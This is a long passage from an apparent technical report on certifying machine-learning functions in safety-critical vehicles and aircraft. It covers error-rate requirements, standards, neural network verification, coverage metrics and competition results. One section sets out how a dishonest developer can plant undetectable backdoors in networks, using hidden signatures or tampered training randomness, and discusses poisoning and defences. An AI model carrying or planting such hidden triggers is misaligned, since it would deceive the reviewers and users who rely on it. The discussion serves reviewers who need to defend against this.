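The larger problem is that the images are not independent. Twelve images from about a second of video show the same sign, in the same light, through the same lens. If glare hides the sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, the system detects the sign in all 12 images or in none, so its chance of missing the sign is 10%, the same as for a single image and 500 times the objective.

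Real misses would fall somewhere in between, but even a little clustering makes the result much worse. In each row below, the network misses 10% of images on average and so meets Pai's requirement. The low-sun case is invented.

| How the misses occur | Chance of missing a sign | Compared with the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Independently on every image | 0.005% | One quarter |
| Low sun on 1 approach in 20, where the miss rate is 50%; elsewhere it is 7.9% | 1.9% | 97 times |
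| All 12 images succeed or fail together | 10% | 500 times |

The limit is very sensitive to whether the images act independently. If they act as a single block on one approach in about 670, and independently on all the others, the system uses up its whole objective.

Pai admits that successive images are correlated and so don't meet the independence condition for using the binomial formula. Pai argues that the requirements satisfy the objective "by construction", and that independence is assumed only to define them, not to verify them. Engineers must verify the system with realistic, correlated data against every requirement on the list, including the original one of 2 missed signs in 10,000.

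The point about verification is right. If a team tests complete approaches to signs and shows that the system misses fewer than 2 in 10,000, it does not matter where the 10% came from. But then the safety argument rests on the test of whole approaches, and the per-image figure adds nothing to it. The claim about construction is circular, because the requirements satisfy the objective only inside a model in which misses are independent. Pai also calls the requirements the worst tolerable case, on the grounds that random failures lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure. But a faded sign or a low sun would produce consistent failure, and an average of 10% does not rule it out.

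A detector can find every sign without meeting the per-image rate. If it always missed the sign in the five most distant images of an approach and always found it in the other seven, its per-image miss rate would be 42%, but it would still detect every sign. The 10% figure is useful to developers as a rough design target. A reviewer should not accept it as the bound, even though testing single images takes much less work than testing thousands of separate approaches. A limit on misses for each difficult condition, such as low sun or a wet lens, would reflect the hazard better than one average.

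### Requirements with conditions attached

Engineers can expose this kind of gap by writing each requirement as an assume-guarantee contract, which states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee when that assumption holds. Two components fit together if the guarantee of one covers the assumption of the next. In the braking system, the counting rule assumes that misses are rare and independent, but the network's requirement guarantees only that they are rare.

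Contracts also help with functions that nobody can fully specify. Pai cites Burton and colleagues, who used them for pedestrian detection. Such a contract does not have to define a pedestrian. It might state that the detector will find a given share of the people within 50 metres of the car if the camera is clean and the light is above a certain level. People can label the test images by eye, and the contract covers only what the rest of the car depends on.

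Reviewers then need to examine the assumptions as carefully as the guarantee. Pai assumes that the camera is calibrated and working, that no data are corrupted in transit, that the processing before the network adds nothing misleading, and that no other object in view could pass for a No Entry sign. Engineers can check the camera and the data link with conventional methods. They cannot keep every airport free of similar-looking objects, so somebody has to survey the airports or replace that assumption with a requirement on false alarms. When an assumption fails, the guarantee no longer applies, so the Tesla that mistook the moon for an amber light would not have broken a contract that assumed there were no round yellow objects in the sky.

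The guarantee may also rest on little evidence. A measured detection rate of 99% is more reliable after 100,000 tests than after 100. According to Pai, later work by Burton's group therefore evaluates such contracts with subjective logic, a form of probability that represents how uncertain each estimate is, but does not explain how to set the target values.

### Linking the limit to data and tests

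A limit on the learned function also affects which data developers collect and how they test. The best-known method for connecting these steps is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) lists AMLAS among the sources for aviation's planned standard.

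AMLAS has six stages. Developers start with the system's hazards and the role of the learned function, then turn the system's safety requirements into performance and robustness requirements for that function. Next they justify the data, the model's training, its verification and finally its integration into the system. Each stage produces evidence and part of the safety case, so a reviewer can trace a hazard to a particular set of test images and back.

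For the sign detector, the hazard is an aircraft entering a closed area without the crew noticing. The safety requirement is to confirm the sign in all but 2 in 10,000 cases. The robustness requirement would list the conditions in which this must hold, such as rain, dusk and worn paint. AMLAS's criteria for data are relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. The team would need correctly labelled images from every part of the 85 metres in each of those conditions, with enough images of the rare conditions for the network to learn them. The team would also keep a separate set of verification data away from the people who train the network, so that they cannot tune the network to it.

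This restores some of the traceability that is lost when a function is learned. The links run from hazards to data and test results instead of to lines of code, and nobody has to explain what a single weight does. But the chain is only as sound as the numbers someone derives from the safety requirement, and a method for organising the argument does not supply them. Pai makes this complaint about research on machine learning safety cases in general, which calls for suitable metrics and limits but rarely shows how to derive them. If the team verified only the per-image rate, it could complete all six stages without noticing the independence problem.

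### Standards for cars, industry and defence

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800 on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262 and its companion, ISO 21448. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI system from those for the vehicle, then use a structured argument, backed by evidence about data, design and testing, to show that the system meets them. The document reasonably sets no general limit on error rates, since a tolerable rate for a parking aid would be far too high for motorway braking. The developer and the reviewer are therefore left with the hardest choice, which is what rate to accept for a particular system.

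For other industries, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 in January 2024. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which are available. For Class III, no known set of methods is enough. The classes give people a common vocabulary, but they do little to settle disputes, which are usually about whether the available methods are good enough for a particular network. A reviewer must already have answered that question to put the network in Class II. Because it is a technical report, TR 5469 also contains no requirements. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to include them.

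US defence practice sets the limit differently. MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's 2012 system safety standard, amended in 2023, uses a criticality index to set how much checking a programme should do on its software, rather than rating the software by its probability of failure. Nagy and Sivapragasam applied this index to their delivery robots, but it does not specify how often a robot may choose the wrong person.

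The department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems also requires such systems to work as intended in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. Such opponents are a problem for any error rate. Pai's failure probability depends on how often each input occurs, and an enemy who discovers which inputs fool a network can make them occur much more often. An error rate measured accurately on a test range could therefore have little relation to the rate in combat.

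### What aviation regulators want to see

Aviation has the most detailed proposals for frozen models, but no finished standard yet. EUROCAE (2026) describes the planned ARP6983 / ED-324 as the first international standard on developing and certifying AI for aircraft and ground equipment. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Worked examples, supporting information and a study of what reinforcement learning would require are due in mid-2027, so the first users may have to apply the standard without them.

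The draft applies to a "machine learning constituent", which means one or more models together with the data processing around them. For the sign detector, this would include both the network and the counting code. This is a good choice because the limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 applies to the two together. Developers must also show that the network still performs as it did in training once it is on the aircraft's computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that testing the hardware and software items separately cannot show this, so engineers have to check it after integrating them.

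The committee's slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is true only if the thresholds are derived from the hazards. The lane-keeping network that accurately measured its distance from a removed marking would have fully met an accuracy threshold. The draft keeps the hazard assessment at system level, but a reviewer should check that somebody has used its results to set the thresholds.

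EASA expects similar evidence. Its guidance centres on "learning assurance", the planned work developers do to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the function performs well enough, including on new and disturbed inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues, from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describe the main objectives. Developers must choose performance measures, test on independent data, document where the data came from and quantify how much worse the model could perform on new inputs than on the data they have. EASA will not at first accept learned functions at level A or B, and it does not lower the level for a network that is only a small part of a larger system.

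In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) ties this evidence to the system's declared operating domain and to the aviation safety assessment. It is less clear how developers should get from the domain to the assessment. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA offers only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the system's operation into requirements for the learned part. Pai makes the same complaint about error rates. A developer could formally meet the objectives with a carefully documented domain, a large test set and a limit that has no justification.

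EASA's binding rules are at an earlier stage than its guidance. The agency published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. The June version of its separate concept paper (EASA, 2026) also covers reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Comments on that version closed on 12 August.

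The FAA has a more basic objection to the planned standard. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency thinks the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the model that ends up in the aircraft. It wants requirements and evidence on six characteristics of the finished model:

- precision, or how closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data
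- behaviour inside and outside the operating domain
- the expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in the output
- sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- completeness of the data across the valid input values

The FAA's argument is stronger. The same careful process can produce two different networks from the same data, and reviewers can't tell from evidence about the process which one is safer. They still need records of how people collected the test data, because an expected error is only meaningful if those data represent real use, and reviewers can't judge that without the records.

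The FAA's list also has a weakness, because it defines intended behaviour as anything the model outputs inside the operating domain and unintended behaviour as anything it outputs outside. By that definition, a sign missed in clear daylight is intended behaviour. Reviewers would have to detect the miss through the list's other characteristics, and an average error would hide such misses if they were rare or clustered.

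The FAA has tried its approach on a real function. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore it. The function is at level D. Collins described the network, its operating domain, the training data and the test results, and the FAA agreed in an approved issue paper how this evidence could meet the existing rules. Cofer, one of the paper's three authors, works for Collins, so the account comes partly from the applicant.

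Collins deliberately chose an easy case, one that resembles the fuel gauge more than the pedestrian detector. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needed much more computing, and engineers can use that algorithm to calculate the right answer for any input they test. They also have a realistic chance of covering the valid input values, as the FAA's last characteristic requires, which is not feasible for camera images.

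## Why most learned functions cannot be analysed exhaustively

Collins can hope to cover the valid inputs of its altitude network, but several obstacles prevent this for most learned functions. A camera can produce more images than anyone could test. No known method proves properties quickly for every network, and for many tasks nobody can write down the property to prove. A dishonest developer can also hide behaviour in a network. A remedy for one of these obstacles often doesn't address the others, so a reviewer who hears that a network "cannot be verified" should ask which obstacles apply.

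### Counting the inputs

Suppose a network has five inputs: a distance, two angles and two speeds. If engineers pick 100 values for each, there are 100⁵, or 10 billion, combinations. A computer that runs the network a million times a second can test them all in under three hours. A network that takes a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, far coarser than a car's camera produces, has 4,096 inputs with 256 possible values each. There are 256⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible images, a number with 9,865 digits, which is too many for even a much faster computer to test.

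Nagy and Sivapragasam write that exhaustive testing is possible in theory for some designs, but that the calculation time makes even small systems almost impossible to analyse. This is too pessimistic for a function with a few coarse inputs, but right for one that takes its inputs at full precision, since five 32-bit numbers have about 10⁴⁸ combinations. The 10 billion cases cover only a grid of input values, and the network could still misbehave between the grid points.

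Engineers can cover the inputs between grid points if they can put an upper limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose they show that a fuel reading never differs by more than half a litre between a grid point and the inputs around it. If every grid point then passes with half a litre to spare, the whole range passes. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding the exact maximum rate of change is intractable in general, even for networks with one hidden layer. A looser upper limit is easier to compute, but it requires a finer grid.

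### Counting the on/off patterns

Analysts can also check the inputs between grid points if the network is built from rectified linear units, each of which is either on or off. Units that are on pass their sums along and units that are off contribute zero, so for any one pattern of on and off units, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. Computers can quickly determine whether a linear formula can exceed a limit, using linear programming. One such calculation covers the infinitely many inputs that share the pattern.

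The standard test case is a set of 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes the five inputs above, has 300 units and recommends a turn or no turn. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes and could replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network has 2³⁰⁰ conceivable on/off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far too many to check one by one.

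Most of these patterns never occur. If one unit switches on when the other aircraft is more than 1 kilometre away, and another when it is more than 2 kilometres away, no input can turn on the second without the first. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, estimate how many patterns remain. For a network with random weights and many more units than inputs, the average is roughly

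$$\frac{(\text{units})^{\text{inputs}}}{\text{inputs}!} = \frac{300^5}{120} \approx 2 \times 10^{10}$$

That is 20 billion patterns, about as many as the grid points, but the patterns cover the input space without gaps. In experiments with networks that learned to read handwritten digits, the number of patterns on flat slices through the input space changed little during training. Since the estimate is an average, a particular network could have far more. Froese and colleagues give a general upper bound, which is just under 10⁵¹ for a network of this shape.

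A solver can skip most of the patterns that do occur. If it can show that a unit's sum stays positive across the whole range under study, it never has to consider the case where that unit is off. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a solver that guesses a unit's state only when it has to, and backtracks if the guess leads to a contradiction. Guessing the states of about 10% of the units often settled all the others. The solver proved one property for 41 of the ACAS Xu networks with about 1.5 million guesses, or about 37,000 per network. This still took four and a half days of computing, and the solver ran out of time on four further networks. Finding a violation can be much quicker. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) reports that, for two of the properties, a pattern-by-pattern search identified the networks that violated them after checking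 a single pattern, and for another property it identified most of the violating networks within 10,000 patterns.

This shortcut depends on the network having few inputs. A 64 by 64 image has more inputs than a 300-unit network has units, so Hanin and Rolnick's limit goes back up to 2³⁰⁰.

### What the worst case does and does not imply

Katz and colleagues also stated that verifying such networks is NP-complete. Verifying a network here means determining whether any allowed input leads to a given kind of output, such as a dangerous one. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, and a fast method for solving one such problem would yield fast methods for all the others. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

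Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in the original proof and repaired them. Their argument starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete puzzle. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or not-B or C". They turn any such puzzle into a network:

1. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
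2. Each clause becomes a small piece of network. For "A or not-B or C", the piece computes 1 − max(0, 1 − a − (1 − b) − c), which is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if none is.
3. The output adds up the clauses. If there are *m* of them, the total is *m* only when all are true.
4. Inputs to a network can also take values such as 0.3, so each input *x* feeds a checking piece that computes max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½. The result is zero only if *x* is exactly 0 or 1.

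The network can output *m* with every checking piece at zero only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. One of the original flaws was that the checking piece accepted every value between 0 and 1.

The on/off units make the question hard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that without them the network is a single linear formula and the question is easy. When the network has these units, the question is hard even with only one hidden layer. It is also hard when the weights can take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

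A reviewer can check a claim that a dangerous input exists more easily than a claim that none exists. A developer can prove that there is one by handing it over, and the reviewer only has to run the network once. A claim that no dangerous input exists may have no short proof, in which case the reviewer has to rely on a long calculation by a solver.

NP-completeness means that any method will probably be slow on some networks, but a particular network need not be hard to verify. The proof uses networks built to encode puzzles, not trained ones. For the ACAS Xu networks, the checks in the standard set of 186 originally took from seconds to days each, and some never finished. By 2023 the annual verification competition allowed 116 seconds for each check, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). *The 6th International Verification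 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that several tools settled many of these checks in under 20 seconds.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves that some networks that are hard to verify remain hard when random noise of about 0.0005 is added to weights between −1 and 1. Their worst-case difficulty therefore does not depend on exact coincidences among the weights, which the noise would destroy. The proof relies on a standard assumption slightly stronger than the usual one, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard.

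A network with few inputs can still be hard to analyse exactly. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the time to go through all the patterns grows only as a power of the number of units. But Froese and colleagues show that this power rises with the number of inputs, and that under another common assumption no method can do essentially better in the worst case. The number of inputs is therefore a better first guide than the number of weights to whether exact analysis is realistic.

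Developers can also use a faster, incomplete method, which sometimes ends without an answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. All these results are for frozen models, but a system that keeps learning becomes a new network with every update.

### When there is no property to prove

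A faster solver doesn't help if nobody can state the property to be verified. For ACAS Xu, engineers can write "if the other aircraft is straight ahead, never report clear of conflict" as limits on a few numbers. They can't do the same for "if the image contains a pedestrian, brake". As *CAMUS* (2019) points out, a formula over pixel values that picked out exactly the images containing a pedestrian would already solve the detection problem. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, since developers need that missing definition to verify the learned function.

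Breaking the concept into parts does not solve this. Salay and Czarnecki observe that a rule defining a pedestrian by legs, torso, arms and head replaces one undefined concept with four. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", and concludes that the dataset must count as part of the specification, which brings back the problem of rare situations missing from the data.

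Researchers therefore usually prove only that small changes to a known image do not change the network's output. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes this as approximating the realistic inputs by small regions around the training examples. If each pixel of a 64 by 64 image of a pedestrian may change by up to two grey levels, the region contains up to 5⁴⁰⁹⁶ images, far more than anyone could test. Yet a photograph of the same pedestrian one step further to the left would normally fall outside it. Such a proof is useful against slight sensor noise, but it does not cover a pedestrian in dark clothing at dusk unless the dataset contains an almost identical picture.

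Some researchers substitute another model for the missing formula. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a second network learns to recognise stop signs, and the property to prove specifies how the driving network must respond whenever the second network detects one. This can only establish that the two networks are consistent with each other, so developers have to train the second on different data to avoid shared mistakes. *Generate and Verify* (2020) describes scenes by meaningful quantities and uses a generative model to turn them into images. The solver then searches over those quantities instead of pixels, which also reduces the counting problem, and people can view any counterexample as an image. The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce, and somebody still has to show that these resemble the images the camera will capture.

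Even when engineers can write down a property, it may be the wrong one. One ACAS Xu property states that when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-rated advice. Katz and colleagues found that 35 networks violated it. Later analysis found this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. For one network, *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) calculates that violations make up at least 2.35% of the inputs that the property covers, so they are not all rare corner cases. People who understood the system had to decide whether the violations found by the solver mattered.

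### Behaviour that a developer has hidden

The obstacles so far arise even when everyone is honest, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest developer. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a network that decides whether to approve loans. The network does well on the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the network approves it. Such planted behaviour is called a backdoor.

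One way to build a backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A company can add a part to the network that looks for a valid signature hidden in the input and changes the output when it finds one. A reviewer who can only run the network would have to forge a signature to find even one input that triggers the change. The backdoor is not guaranteed to stay hidden from a reviewer who can read the weights, because they might notice the added part.

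Goldwasser and colleagues' other method withstands inspection of the weights, but they prove this only for certain simple kinds of network, including one with a single hidden layer of rectified linear units. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. No efficient test can then distinguish the result from an honestly trained network, even with access to all the weights and training data. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems of the kind used in cryptography are hard to solve.

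This result is in one respect worse than NP-completeness, because it gives a dishonest supplier a method for building networks with hidden behaviour that reviewers cannot detect. Random testing does not help, since the triggering inputs almost never occur by chance. The network could meet its error-rate limit and still fail whenever the holder of the key wants it to. The result also weakens the FAA's case for examining the finished model rather than the development process. If reviewers do not trust the supplier, they need control over training, including the source of its random numbers.

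The result covers only behaviour that somebody planted on purpose, so it does not show that networks pick up undetectable behaviour by accident. The stronger proof originally covered only simple networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) has since extended undetectability to a large class of deep networks, but for a different kind of backdoor, which makes very different inputs produce unusually similar outputs.

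An attacker who can only corrupt the labels of training examples does not get this protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that if a network can learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender who has as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. Kaneko's experiments on four language models are consistent with this. However, the defender must first obtain examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest part.

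Engineers can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Adding random noise to every input can mask the trigger, but only if they know roughly how much the trigger alters the input, and too much noise ruins the network's ordinary performance. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that backdoors can be removed without being detected in some cases, depending on the pattern of correct answers in the task. More training on clean data may not be enough, since the signature-based backdoor can survive it.

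### Neuron coverage as a substitute for code coverage

Testers who cannot prove a property or try every input may still want to measure how much of the network their tests exercise. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage for this purpose, defined as the share of units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Code coverage is not a useful measure here because almost any input runs all the code. A full set of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units in three networks, which left room for further tests to increase coverage.

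Neuron coverage can reach 100% when a test has visited very few of a network's on/off patterns. If a single input switched on all 300 units of an ACAS Xu network, coverage at a threshold of zero would be 100%, but the test would have visited only one of perhaps 20 billion patterns. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% coverage, and reports that corner-case behaviour remained to be found after full coverage. The large difference between the figures from 25 inputs and from 10,000 suggests that the score depends heavily on the network and the threshold. Coverage is also a poor guide to how well a network withstands altered inputs, as the title of *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) indicates.

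Researchers responded with finer measures. Some divide each unit's range of values into sections and count how many the tests reach, and others look for values outside the range seen in training. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), the rationale is that states which ordinary inputs rarely produce are more likely to accompany errors on unusual inputs. This is plausible and gives testers a reason to use coverage when looking for new test cases, but not a way to know when they have tested enough.

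Some of the finer measures are also impractical. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) lists one for which the computation needed grows with the square of both the number of tests and the number of units. For 1,000 tests on a network with a million units, it needs on the order of 10¹⁸ steps. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examine a leading measure from 2023 and find that its score can fall when testers add a test and can depend on the order of the tests. They also question the experiments that supported it. Because more testing can lower the score, a reviewer could hardly use it to set a pass mark.

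Code coverage is useful mainly because engineers can explain the gaps it reveals. Even a well-behaved coverage measure for neural networks would lack this benefit, because a unit that the tests never activate usually has no readable rule or requirement behind it. Low coverage can still suggest that the tests are too similar, but high coverage is not evidence that a network is safe.

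## Mathematical proof about the function and the whole control loop

A mathematical proof covers every input in a stated range, whereas a coverage score describes only the inputs that somebody tried. Engineers have been able to produce such proofs for small learned functions since at least 2001. Some proofs concern a single network output, while others concern the whole machine as it moves. The difference matters because one set of aircraft networks passed most checks of single outputs and still steered simulated aircraft into collisions.

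### The fuel gauge: a grid and a limit on slope

The fuel-gauge network is the simplest case. Wilkinson and colleagues report that its developers could guarantee good behaviour between test points, but do not explain how. *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (Zakrzewski, 2001) describes a method from Goodrich, one of the two companies involved. Engineers compare the network with the lookup table it replaces at every point of a uniform grid. They then use the steepest possible slope of each function to calculate the largest error possible between grid points.

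Take a single input, the tilt of the tank, with test points 0.1 degrees apart. At two neighbouring points the network reads 1.0 and 1.4 litres too high. Suppose the error cannot change by more than 20 litres per degree. Moving right from the first point, the error can climb at most along a line with that slope, and the same holds moving left from the second point. The highest error that both limits allow is where the two lines cross:

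$$e_{\max} = \frac{e_1+e_2}{2} + \frac{K h}{2} = \frac{1.0+1.4}{2}+\frac{20\times 0.1}{2} = 2.2$$

Here K is the slope limit and h is the spacing between points. The error in this gap cannot exceed 2.2 litres, though it may never exceed 1.4. Engineers repeat the calculation for every gap and take the largest result. If that is too high, they can halve the spacing, which halves the second term.

The slope limit comes from the weights. In a network with one input and one hidden layer, unit *i* multiplies the input by a weight *wᵢ*, applies an S-shaped curve whose slope never exceeds some constant *s*, and multiplies the result by an output weight *vᵢ*. Its contribution therefore cannot change faster than *s*|*wᵢvᵢ*|, and for the whole network

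$$K_{\text{network}} \le s\sum_i |w_i v_i|$$

This limit is safe but often too high, because it assumes that every unit is at its steepest at once and that no two cancel each other out. Adding the steepest slope of the lookup table gives a limit for the error.

The network for a real tank takes several inputs, from sensors that partly duplicate each other. Zakrzewski's patent on the same approach, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, lays the grid over the physical state of the tank instead of the sensor signals. The state might consist of two attitude angles, fuel height, fuel temperature and the magnitude of the acceleration. A simulation computes the sensor signals for each state, and the network estimates the fuel quantity from them. Adding sensors therefore adds no dimensions to the grid, and the grid leaves out combinations of signals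 that no tank could produce. Engineers can account for sensor noise as a separate error term if they know how large the noise can get.

With 100 values per quantity, each additional quantity multiplies the number of grid points by 100. Zakrzewski (2004), in *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks*, acknowledges that this growth restricts the method to functions with few dimensions. The paper's alternative is random sampling, which takes the same amount of work in any number of dimensions but only estimates how likely a failure is.

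The patent argues that certifying a trained network should be no harder than certifying a lookup table, because a frozen network behaves consistently and engineers can verify it without considering its training. This is convincing for the fuel gauge, because a trusted table exists and the proof shows how far the network can differ from it. But the guarantee holds only relative to the simulation. In flight, fuel sloshes and some sensors respond late, so the network may receive combinations of signals that a simulation of still fuel never produced, and its reading could be wrong even though the proof remains valid.

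### Intervals and splitting

Newer methods don't need a grid. The simplest of them, interval propagation, passes whole ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. Consider a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and two rectified linear units:

$$y = \max(0,\; x_1-x_2) + \max(0,\; x_2-x_1)$$

The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs a value between 0 and 1. Their sum, y, therefore lies between 0 and 2.

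This range is correct but too wide. The two units can never both be on, because x₁ cannot be both larger and smaller than x₂. The interval calculation misses this because it tracks the range of each unit separately. It therefore cannot prove the property "y never exceeds 1.5", although the property is true.

Splitting the problem into two cases recovers the connection. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second unit is off and y = x₁ − x₂, which lies between 0 and 1. If x₁ is smaller, the first unit is off and y = x₂ − x₁, which also lies between 0 and 1. The two cases cover all inputs, so y always lies between 0 and 1.

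Branch and bound repeats this until it has an answer:

1. Calculate bounds on the output for the whole input range. If they satisfy the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, look for a counterexample, meaning a specific input that violates the property. If one turns up, stop.
3. Otherwise, split the range into smaller cases and treat each in the same way.

The search would quickly find the counterexample x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 to the property "y never exceeds 0.8". For large networks, the number of cases can grow until the search runs out of time, as expected for an NP-complete problem.

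Tools can split on the state of a unit, as above, or on the inputs. Cutting each input range in half gives four small squares, and interval propagation on each also yields at most 1. Splitting on inputs works well when there are few inputs, but tools for image networks usually split on units.

Better bounds reduce the need to split. Instead of a fixed number, a tool can limit each unit by a straight line. For any z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

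$$y \le \frac{x_1-x_2+1}{2} + \frac{x_2-x_1+1}{2} = 1$$

The inputs cancel, which gives the exact upper limit without any splitting. This method is called linear bound propagation, and the strongest current tools combine it with branch and bound.

### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Before Katz and colleagues published the Reluplex solver in 2017, tools could handle networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units, whereas the ACAS Xu networks have 300 units each. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear constraints. It represents each unit by two variables, its input sum and its output value, and temporarily allows values that violate the rule relating them. The solver then repairs these violations one at a time, and assumes a unit's state only if these repairs are not enough.

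Katz and colleagues proved that the ACAS Xu networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never advise it when the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. Such proofs took days of computing and are now mainly of historical interest. In the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, three tools settled all 186 standard ACAS Xu checks, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47.

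Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026, compared with eight teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A check consists of one network, one property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track, or 94%. The results that Ladner and colleagues report for it vary widely between sets of checks:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
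|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Artificial "lattice" networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Photographs, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Photographs, small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

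The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest lattice network has 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and the tool settled every check in its set. The transformers are about a thousandth of that size but use more complicated operations than rectified linear units, and the tool left more than a third of their checks open. The designers of the transformer set had removed the easy cases, so it looks harder than a random selection would.

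The overall 94% also depends on the mix of checks. Nearly a third of them concerned tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and without these the share falls to 91%. Participants also vote on which sets belong in the main track. A reviewer therefore can't conclude that a tool would settle 94% of the questions about a particular car or aircraft.

Most of the properties for image networks again cover only small changes to a known image. For the transformers, the label must stay the same when each colour value changes by at most 1 on a scale of 255. One set of checks for indoor robots covers camera movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than the camera moves when the robot moves.

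Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. One network, trained to withstand changes of 2 on the 255-point scale, labels 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of all test images, the label is correct and α,β-CROWN could prove it stable. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8, these figures are 57.2% and 35.5%.

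### Wrong answers and rounding errors

Verifiers are software and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 of these failures because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one. Vibecheck, which came second and settled 92% of the checks, had none. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

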